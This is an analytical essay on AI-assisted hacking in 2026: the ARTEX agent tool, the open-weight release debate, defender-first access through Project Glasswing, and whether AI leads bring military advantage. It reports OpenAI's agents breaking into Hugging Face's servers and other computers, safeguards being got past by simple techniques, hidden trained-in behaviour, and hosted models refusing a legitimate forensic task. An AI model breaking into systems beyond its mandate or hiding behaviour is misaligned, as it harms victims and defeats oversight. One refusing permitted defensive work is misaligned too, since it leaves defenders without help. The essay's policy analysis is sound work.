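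### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. His reason was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, with little sign that much had changed. He expected incidents to increase in a way that "looks more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He thought the evidence was going against people who feared open weights, who had in effect predicted unprecedented harm.

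Some critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. That is true of Anthropic's cautious wording but hardly of Wiblin's. A better objection is that a month was too short to judge, since the alarming disclosures and the reports of more hacking came soon after Wiblin wrote.

His argument also uses a release in August to judge what a release in April would have done. Between April and August, Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers could have searched for those flaws at the same time as defenders. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it everywhere, so nobody knows how much safer the world was by August. But GLM-5.3's first months can show at most that such a release was survivable after defenders had time to prepare.

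Lambert partly revised his view on October 30. He still largely stood by it but was nervous, and he admitted that he wasn't a security expert and should have defined "fine". He now expected that companies would be forced to change how they work with software, and that this would be expensive. He thought "fine" was still a suitable word for people who already expected AI to bring trouble, but that it understated what was coming for others.

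A prediction can't be checked if it depends on how gloomy the reader was beforehand. Elsewhere in the piece, Lambert draws a more useful line between technology companies having to work extra hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure actually failing. By early December, the first had clearly happened. The second had seemed possible in mid-November, when Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks had outages within days of one another. But Stanton (2026) reported at the time, in *What is ARTEX?*, that officials hadn't linked any of these outages to a cyberattack.

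He also argues that an attack such as Epoch's is only one stage of a crime, because the criminal still has to bring victims to the web page and profit from what the attack steals. That applies to a lone beginner, but established gangs already know how to do both and may have lacked only a cheap way to hack the browser.

### Which models attackers use

Much of the detailed evidence concerns ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents carry out the stages of a break-in, from studying the target to copying its data. A Chinese engineer published it in July, a month before GLM-5.3's weights came out. ARTEX doesn't include an AI model, and users can connect it to almost any. So knowing that an attacker used ARTEX isn't enough to tell whether they downloaded a model or rented one.

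The FBI issued an alert about the AI hacking tool ARTEX on November 13. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that criminals and state hackers had used it, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Most of the alert's cases came from companies, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). In one, attackers stole personal information from South Korean financial institutions, affecting about 67,000 people. In another, they got into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

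The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, saying he had built it for research and authorized testing, but other people kept sharing copies. Someone hid a back door in one copy, which users downloaded about 9,000 times. Some would-be attackers may therefore have given strangers control of their computers.

In the best-documented campaign, which began on October 17, a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. A person supervised agents that worked on several targets at once. CrowdStrike linked the group to China but not to Chinese intelligence. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the models as DeepSeek and another commercial model. EconoTimes adds that the second was a subscription service that CrowdStrike couldn't identify for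 certain. If so, the attackers combined a model from an open-weight developer with one they rented.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described attacks on Asian organizations in July that also involved DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models weren't the best downloadable ones for hacking. In AISI's tests that month, its V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 but cost a small fraction as much to run. Attackers may have preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap and familiar. They can also use it through DeepSeek's own service, so these cases don't prove that anyone had downloaded the weights.

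Attackers misuse closed models as well. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. Between May and August 2026, before GLM-5.3 was available to download, CrowdStrike identified four attackers whose AI agents chose actions and ran commands by themselves.

Attackers still use older methods. Google's annual report on its 2025 investigations found that attackers used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious programs, but that human mistakes and weak systems still caused most successful break-ins. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant compare the new agent programs to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, legitimate security testing tools that criminals adopted years ago.

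Nobody can reliably estimate from these cases what share of attacks involves each kind of model. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own customers' accounts for misuse, but they can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer. Their reports will therefore contain plenty of closed-model misuse even if most attackers have moved to open weights. Security companies see the commands used against victims, which look much the same whichever model wrote them. They learn most about attackers who carelessly leave their own tools exposed.

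### What a few months can show

Slow uptake, undetected attacks and successful defense could each produce the record so far, and all three are probably part of the explanation.

The use of AI hacking tools still seemed to be spreading in November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control pages were exposed on the internet between June 1 and November 24, and that 90% of them first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program. Some belong to researchers and companies testing their own systems, so this isn't a count of attackers. But if the use of such tools was still growing that quickly in November, the results from September are a poor guide to what follows. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Epoch thought might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, had been downloadable for only a month by then.

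Attacks can also stay hidden for a long time. Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders. If an attack that started on September 1 had stayed hidden as long, the victim would have discovered it on November 16, well after Lambert first judged that little had changed. Spies try to stay hidden much longer, and a company that finds them may not announce it.

Whether defenders succeeded against Vapor Panda depends on what counts as success. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of the 200 or more organizations the group targeted, which is fewer than 5%. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, wrote that the group had compromised 140 targets, which is up to 70%. The two figures are compatible if the group gained a foothold in many organizations and did more in only a few. Nine is also a minimum, since CrowdStrike could confirm only the activity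 it could see.

Figures from 2027 should help distinguish between the three explanations. If attackers were slow to adopt the models, serious break-ins will increase even if developers publish no better ones. If many attacks went unnoticed, companies will start disclosing intrusions that began in the autumn of 2026. If defenders are coping, attempts will keep rising while severe incidents stay level, as they did at Rapid7 in October.

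## Does restricting a powerful model delay attackers more than defenders?

Restricting a model delays people who have no other way to get one like it. That includes most amateur criminals, but also many hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers. A spy agency may steal a similar model, or copy one by distillation, before hospitals have anything comparable. So a safety-minded developer can have the best model and still leave defenders worse equipped than their most skilled attackers.

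### Marginal risk

How much danger a release adds depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate this marginal risk for open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Say exactly who might do what harm, and how.
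2. Estimate how much of that harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Look at the existing defenses.
4. Give evidence of what the release would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose criminals steal $100 million a year from small businesses with fake invoices, and a new open-weight model would raise that to $106 million. If better email filters could cheaply prevent half of that increase, the model's marginal risk would be about $3 million a year, even though it could write every fake invoice.

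In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate the marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that testers still seldom make the comparison needed to estimate it. The framework adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, partly because users can train the model further.

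An average can also hide big differences between users. A new model may not help a spy agency at all if it already has a similar one, but it may greatly help a teenager who doesn't.

### Who finds a substitute first?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this question mathematically. A developer restricts a powerful AI model, and everyone else looks for a substitute good enough for the same task. They might steal one, distill one, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign company to publish one.

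Skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate of λS a year and ordinary defenders at a rate of λD. The rates are constant, so a group's chance of success next month is the same however long it has already waited. The average wait is 1 ÷ λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is

1 − e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. He chose them as illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones.

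| | Skilled attackers | Ordinary defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one after a year | 61% | 50% |
| What an immediate release adds to that chance | 39 points | 50 points |

A release raises both chances to 100%. In this example, it raises the defenders' chance more, because they were less likely to have a substitute.

Commey also proves a more general result. If access counts for less the later it comes, restriction gives skilled attackers more total access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With a discount rate of ρ a year, a group's total is

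λ ÷ [ρ × (λ + ρ)],

which always rises with λ. At Commey's rate of 0.35, skilled attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of immediate access and defenders 1.90, a difference of a little over two months. This is only an average. With the baseline rates, defenders still find a substitute before the attackers 42% of the time.

The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, a release has added 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders.

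The result can also reverse if attackers get more out of the same AI model. At the baseline rates, a release adds more useful ability for skilled attackers than for defenders after a year if the model is at least 1.3 times as useful to the attackers. That isn't a large margin, given how long many organizations take to install software fixes.

Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which is hard to reconcile with events in 2026. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, both could download it on the same day, but they differed in how soon they could use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running Kimi K3. A state agency can easily provide these and a small hospital can't, although the hospital could pay a hosting company. Commey accepts that his model leaves out shared events such as a public release. If most substitutes arrive as free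 downloads, λS and λD are closer together than his baseline suggests, and the difference between skilled attackers and defenders depends more on money and staff.

### Faster attackers don't settle the case for release

Besides skilled attackers, Commey includes opportunistic ones, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't steal or train one. Their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero, so a release adds nearly 100 points for them.

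Opportunistic attackers don't have to be very dangerous to change the answer. Suppose a point of access does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in skilled attackers' hands. On the baseline figures, a release then comes out 11 points ahead after a year. Opportunistic attackers have nearly 100 points, and they cancel that advantage if each point does 11% as much harm as a skilled attacker's.

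A release also cannot be undone, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is poor. But waiting has drawbacks too if attackers are already using a similar model.

Restrictions can keep even defenders who have paid for access to a leading developer's model from using it in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company's security team wanted AI help reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The hosted commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the records private. This is one incident, and nobody has counted how often such refusals happen.

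Commey compared policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about attackers, defenders, benefits and losses. Publishing the weights with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of them. Giving defenders a head start before publication was best in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions he considered. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent restriction was best in 32.3% of cases, almost the same share as publication with safeguards. The percentages are less informative than the pattern behind them, which is that permanent restriction does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes. Those conditions may fit help with making a pathogen more closely than help with hacking, where the best downloadable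 models are only months behind.

### Giving defenders a head start

Defender-first access means giving selected defenders a powerful model before wider release, so they can fix weaknesses first. It is meant to slow opportunistic attackers without slowing the people who repair important software.

The head start is useful only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and the public release comes after τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

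μ ÷ (μ + λS) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λS) × τ)].

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no public release. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the release date. The table uses invented deployment rates. Its second row uses an average wait of 5.5 months, the midpoint of the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability that AISI measured in July.

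| Attackers' average wait | Six-month head start, deployment takes six months on average | Twelve-month head start, same deployment speed | Six-month head start, deployment takes three months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 years | 52% | 64% | 74% |
| 5.5 months | 42% | 47% | 62% |

Defenders gain more from deploying twice as fast than from doubling their head start, particularly if attackers are quick. Commey gives an extreme case in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. Defenders then succeed 11% of the time, whether their head start is one year or unlimited.

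The 42% estimate is probably too pessimistic if attackers are mainly waiting for an open-weight model. A constant rate gives them a one-in-six chance of finding a substitute in the first month, which is unlikely if they depend on a developer that is several months behind. If they always had to wait exactly 5.5 months, the defender's chance of success would be 60%. But the formula describes only one typical defender. A good result for that defender still leaves many others exposed, and attackers can choose among them.

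### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried defender-first access on a large scale in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

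Most of the world's organizations were still left out, but a few well-chosen participants can protect many others. When Apple fixes the iPhone's software, every owner can install the fix without using Mythos Preview.

The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another find was a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers had fixed both before the announcement.

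Companies that repaired their own products made fast progress. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

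Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, took longer to fix. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws it rated serious in more than 1,000 projects. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had fixed 75. Across all severities, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had been fixed, according to Anthropic's public count that day, quoted by the security site Openwall (2026).

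The security writer Bruce Schneier found it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic can reasonably answer that describing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. The usual deadline for disclosing a flaw is 90 days after its discovery, and in May many of those deadlines had not yet passed. But Anthropic also admitted that it was adding to the work of overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly.

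Open-source repairs were still far behind nearly five months into the project, around the time GLM-5.3 became downloadable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 26,153 findings by then, about 10% of which had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, still less than 2% of the findings.

Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data about software flaws, but he took the figures from Anthropic's own records. Nobody had checked most of the findings, and some would turn out to be wrong or minor, so the figures don't mean that attackers had 26,000 dangerous flaws to choose from. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

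On this evidence, the head start helped companies like Mozilla much more than volunteer projects. The model found flaws in both groups' software, but Mozilla had paid staff to fix them. More money for maintainers might have protected more people than a longer delay before such models became public.

### Checking who the users are

OpenAI let in more people than Anthropic did. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting from limiting what its models can do to checking who uses them. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after identity checks. Those who qualified for a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, would get fewer refusals when asking for help with security work.

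OpenAI names US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among the participants. It also let CAISI and AISI test the model. With the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered several levels of access. Verified defenders get more help, but the service still restricts some dangerous requests.

A larger program reaches more defenders but is also more likely to admit an impostor. If the checks wrongly admit one applicant in 1,000, a program with 50 members has about a 5% chance of including an impostor, while one with 5,000 members almost certainly includes several. OpenAI can still watch what members do and close their accounts, so an impostor is less dangerous than a leaked copy of the weights.

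Anthropic has since shifted toward a similar approach. In October it opened a program that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels.

Governments can narrow access again. Martin reports that in June the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. An order like that excludes foreign defenders as well as attackers, and many maintainers of important open-source software aren't American.

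### Saxe's case against restriction

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting powerful models makes people much less safe. Attackers already have open-weight models that are a few months behind the best closed ones, and they can remove the safeguards and train the models further for hacking. They are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developer's staff may catch them. Restricting closed models therefore mostly hurts defenders.

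He also thinks defenders can gain more from AI than attackers. They far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check their software before anyone attacks it. A skilled team can already break into almost any organization by ordinary means, so better AI adds little for that team. Defenders have been losing for years, which gives them a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

Saxe concludes that developers of closed models should make the models' hacking abilities widely available while watching for abuse. Some of Anthropic's figures support him. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. By the same date, Anthropic knew of less than a twentieth as many open-source fixes resulting from its reports. The comparison makes the public model look better than it is, because companies can change their own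 code without waiting for a volunteer and the flaws may have been less serious. But it is still good evidence that ordinary defenders can fix many flaws with a publicly available model.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that in May no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If that was right, Saxe's plan depended on monitoring that didn't yet work well enough. Anthropic wanted to release models of this class once the monitoring did work well enough, so Anthropic and Saxe disagree mainly about how many months to wait before releasing closed models.

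Saxe and AISI also draw different conclusions from the lag of a few months before downloadable models match the best closed ones. Saxe concludes that restriction can't stop attackers for long, while AISI treats the lag as advance notice of what is coming. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects models as good as today's best closed ones to be downloadable in 2027. A few months is enough time to repair a browser but not to replace a hospital's old computers, so the notice helps some defenders more than others.

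Saxe's argument is weakest on opportunistic attackers. If skilled teams can already break in anywhere, a better model helps people without those skills most, and restriction delays them longest. He pointed out in July that AI had caused no sudden crisis. But attacks rose sharply in October, though nobody has shown that the strongest downloadable models were responsible.

Saxe also wants American developers to publish stronger open-weight models. He worries that companies in democracies could otherwise come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers and that the Chinese government indirectly controls. A developer can't send orders to downloaded weights, but it could have trained hidden behavior into them, so his worry has some basis. He says this danger dramatically outweighs the help that attackers would get from American weights, but he doesn't estimate either. His case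 for wide access to closed models is stronger, because a developer can withdraw that access if he turns out to be wrong.

### Safeguards in open-weight models

A developer that wants to publish weights can train the model to refuse harmful requests. A skilled attacker can remove this training, but Commey shows that it may still be worthwhile if it deters enough opportunistic attackers without hindering defenders too much. In his baseline, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defense.

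The leading open-weight models of 2026 probably fell well short of the 62%. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. The Decoder reported in July that Kimi K3 helped testers develop attacks without resisting. Its successor refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. If a model doesn't refuse, an opportunistic attacker doesn't need to know how to remove its safeguards.

Moonshot instead removed material about hacking from the training data for that successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the model would learn less about it. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). China had proposed its own export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier, so Moonshot may have had more than one motive.

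Moonshot had noticed that Kimi was getting better at hacking as its training continued. It traced this to security material in the model's general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises. Then it tested the model on recently published flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an attack that could run any code on the target.

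Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The published version solved 81% of hacking tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of hacking is careful programming, and a company can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

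Leaving hacking knowledge out of a released model is a compromise between withholding the model and releasing it with everything it could have learned. This is harder to undo than refusals, because an attacker can't restore missing knowledge by deleting a few lines of code. But a determined group could train the model on hacking material or download a different model. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, more than the trimmed Kimi did.

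Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This marginal risk argument depends on closed models being a substitute for open-weight ones. An amateur criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards gains more from downloading an open-weight model than a comparison of test scores suggests.

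## Would a country with better AI models gain a military advantage?

A country with better AI models would probably gain a military advantage, but a lead of a few months is unlikely to bring lasting dominance by itself. The advantage would come soonest in intelligence and hacking, where an agency can use a new model almost as soon as it has one. It would come much later in anything that factories have to build. A country that was slow to use its better models could lose the advantage altogether.

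### Lasting dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the boldest version of the idea, a "decisive strategic advantage" in technology and other resources that would let its owner take complete control of the world. Whether the first developer gets one depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish that change before the rival began if it took a week. If it took five years, the rival would start six months later and never be very far behind.

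Amodei's 2026 argument is about countries and doesn't depend on one of them controlling the whole world. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would risk losing control of AI. Even if they avoided that, he expected them to become strong enough to "militarily dominate democracies", with AI-driven drones as one means. He concluded that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

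Amodei expects so much from a lead in AI because powerful AI could do so much work. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which each copy of the model works at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million experts.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to military dominance. Suppose a country far behind in AI has 300 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and the leading country can destroy or intercept 97% of them. Nine would still arrive, which is enough to deter almost any government. To dominate a nuclear power, the leading country would need near-perfect defenses or a way to disable the other side's command system without warning, and it would have to rely on either one without a realistic test. Dominating countries that have no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies would be much easier.

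### From a better model to military power

Armed forces collect far more images and intercepted messages than their analysts can study. The American military sorts some of this material with Maven, a data platform run by the company Palantir, and Claude used to do part of that work. A better model can find more targets and make fewer mistakes, but this helps only until something else runs short. If analysts find ten targets a day and the artillery can hit twenty, a model that finds a hundred would only double the number of strikes.

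A lead in AI turns into military power fastest in cyber operations, because an agency needs little besides the model, computers and skilled operators. In June 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) covered a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying service, was already attacking foreign networks with Anthropic's strongest model, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Access to a foreign network can be very valuable, but it may vanish when the victim repairs the flaw that allowed it, so a government can't stockpile it like ammunition.

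Better models can also help engineers design weapons, but engineers still have to build and test prototypes, and a test flight takes just as long for a country with better models. Military planners can use a model to compare thousands of possible operations in an afternoon. But the model has few recent wars between major powers to learn from, and commanders have to decide how far to trust it.

Production depends least on who has the best model. Bauschard points out that somebody has to find the minerals, make the components, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished drones to where the fighting is. He cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, though the counts vary with the definition of a data center. Having more data centers helps with intelligence, hacking and design. China's advantage is in manufacturing, which matters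 more once a war starts using up equipment.

### Why inventors don't always benefit most

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a new kind of weapon costs money and requires the armed forces to reorganize, which may mean that powerful officers lose their commands and old skills lose their value. Britain built the first aircraft carriers during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies learned to make carriers the main striking force of a fleet.

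In Horowitz's theory, the first country to master a weapon may stay ahead for a long time if the weapon is very expensive and very disruptive to adopt, because few others can copy it. AI models are unusual because a follower can download one for almost nothing but will still find it hard to reorganize an army around it. So the advantage may go to whichever country reorganizes first, even if its models are some months older.

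Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in most industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States gained more economic power because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools through many industries. On this view, a country should care more about how many of its firms and agencies can use a good model than about who has the best one.

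The changes Ding studied took decades, so they are a limited guide to a crisis that might unfold in two years. Unlike electric motors, AI may also do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. But officials would still have to approve its use on secret networks, and generals would still have to agree to give up their tanks.

### How many months of a lead reach the field?

Slow procurement doesn't by itself erase a lead. If both countries take equally long to put a model to use, the leader stays just as many months ahead in the field. What matters is the difference between them:

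lead in the field = lead in models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

If one country's models are six months ahead of another's and both countries take 18 months to field them, the leader's military is also six months ahead. If the follower takes only 12 months, the lead disappears, and if it takes nine, its soldiers get the better system three months before the leader's do. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models in 2026 was only several months, so a modest difference in bureaucratic speed could cancel it.

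Evidence from Ukraine favors the adoption view. As a drone nears its target, jamming often cuts its link to the pilot, so Ukrainian companies equip drones with software that can recognize the target and finish the approach alone. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) puts the hit rate at 70% to 80% with this software and 10% to 20% without it. At the midpoints of those ranges, Ukraine needs an average of about 1.3 drones per hit with the software and 6.7 without it.

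That large military gain came from small programs running on cheap chips that couldn't hold a frontier model. Both armies also got around jamming with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which requires no advanced AI. These examples don't rule out a bigger effect from stronger models, such as ones that coordinate thousands of drones at once. So far, though, the side that adapted its equipment fastest has gained more than it could have from a better chatbot.

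Chinese defense experts have complained about many of the same obstacles that Western armies face. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of their articles and found worries about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders couldn't trust. The experts may have stressed problems to win funding, and the review predates current models. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little chance to see how well its forces use what they buy.

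More recent evidence comes from the United States. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed official who said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The department's own platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let the official build agents or connect a model to an email inbox. This is one person's impression of office work, but the difference is twelvefold, and it comes from rules and missing connections. A country whose models were several months behind could still benefit more from them if it let its staff use them properly.

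Changing models is slow too. The Defense Department took a little over seven months to stop using Claude after falling out with Anthropic in February 2026. Officials had aimed to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was running in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report on a BBC story. If an army needs seven months to switch to a better model and its rival needs one, the army loses six months of its lead with each switch.

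Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because its developer might have fallen behind. The department now uses several models, which should make the next switch faster and makes the armed forces less dependent on any one company being ahead.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI becomes domination. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has better robots, more factories using AI, or stronger defenses against hacking. The best model might also be overtaken within a month.

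He suggests asking instead about particular abilities: whether an advantage helps with attack or defense, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next release. In his example, a lead would matter if a Chinese system could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems couldn't detect the attacks, stop them or recover from them. This is a better standard than a general ranking, and on the public evidence neither country met it in 2026.

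Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating it as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. The criticism is only partly fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes mentions the danger that Chinese projects would lose control. But the passage also describes American companies as "carefully preventing" that danger, which seems generous because Amodei's essay was prompted partly by OpenAI's agents breaking into other computers. If American companies can't reliably control their systems either, an American lead protects democracies less than Amodei suggests.

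Supporters of the argument can reply that small leads will soon matter more because AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. He has compared a three-year lead to Marines facing medieval swordsmen. At twice the old speed, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, three years' worth of progress takes 18 months. At ten times the old speed, it would take 3.6 months, about as long as the gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026.

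This is the best reason to take Bostrom's scenario seriously, and it makes earlier technologies less reassuring as precedents. But factories and test ranges wouldn't also speed up tenfold. If both countries took a year to turn a design into weapons, the leader would have much better weapons for 3.6 months before the follower fielded similar ones. It would have to build enough of them and win within that time, and Ukraine and Russia each use millions of drones a year. An agency can copy a hacking tool in seconds, so a short lead would become dangerous first in cyber operations, and perhaps in finding hidden forces.

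### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

A country that expected to lose everything in a few months might act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They argue that if one state came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state can expect to achieve it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

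Rivals would start with spying and then try to spoil training runs by hacking or bribing insiders. If that failed, they could attack power stations or, at the extreme, fire missiles at data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this situation, and want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centers away from cities, and letting rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic.

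If they are right, falling behind is less dangerous than the capability-gap argument implies, because the country in second place can still stop the first from dominating it. Being ahead is also less valuable, because the leader can't fully use its lead without risking an attack.

The plan depends on spies recognizing the right moment. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough or perceive one that hasn't happened. Satellites can count data centers, but they can't detect a better algorithm, which may be a few pages of text. If an agency has even a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to dominate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 40%.

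*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND paper (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), questions the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after a visible attack. Under MAIM, it has to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a project that hasn't yet hurt anyone. If the target is a data center in a nuclear-armed country, the threat may be hard to believe, and carrying it out could start the war it was meant to prevent.

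Sabotage may also gain little time. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and restart a spoiled training run, so a hacking attack might delay it by only a few weeks. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that repeated delays are enough if rivals keep catching up in the meantime. This reply is less convincing if AI research is speeding up, because rivals would have only a few months to notice the danger and act.

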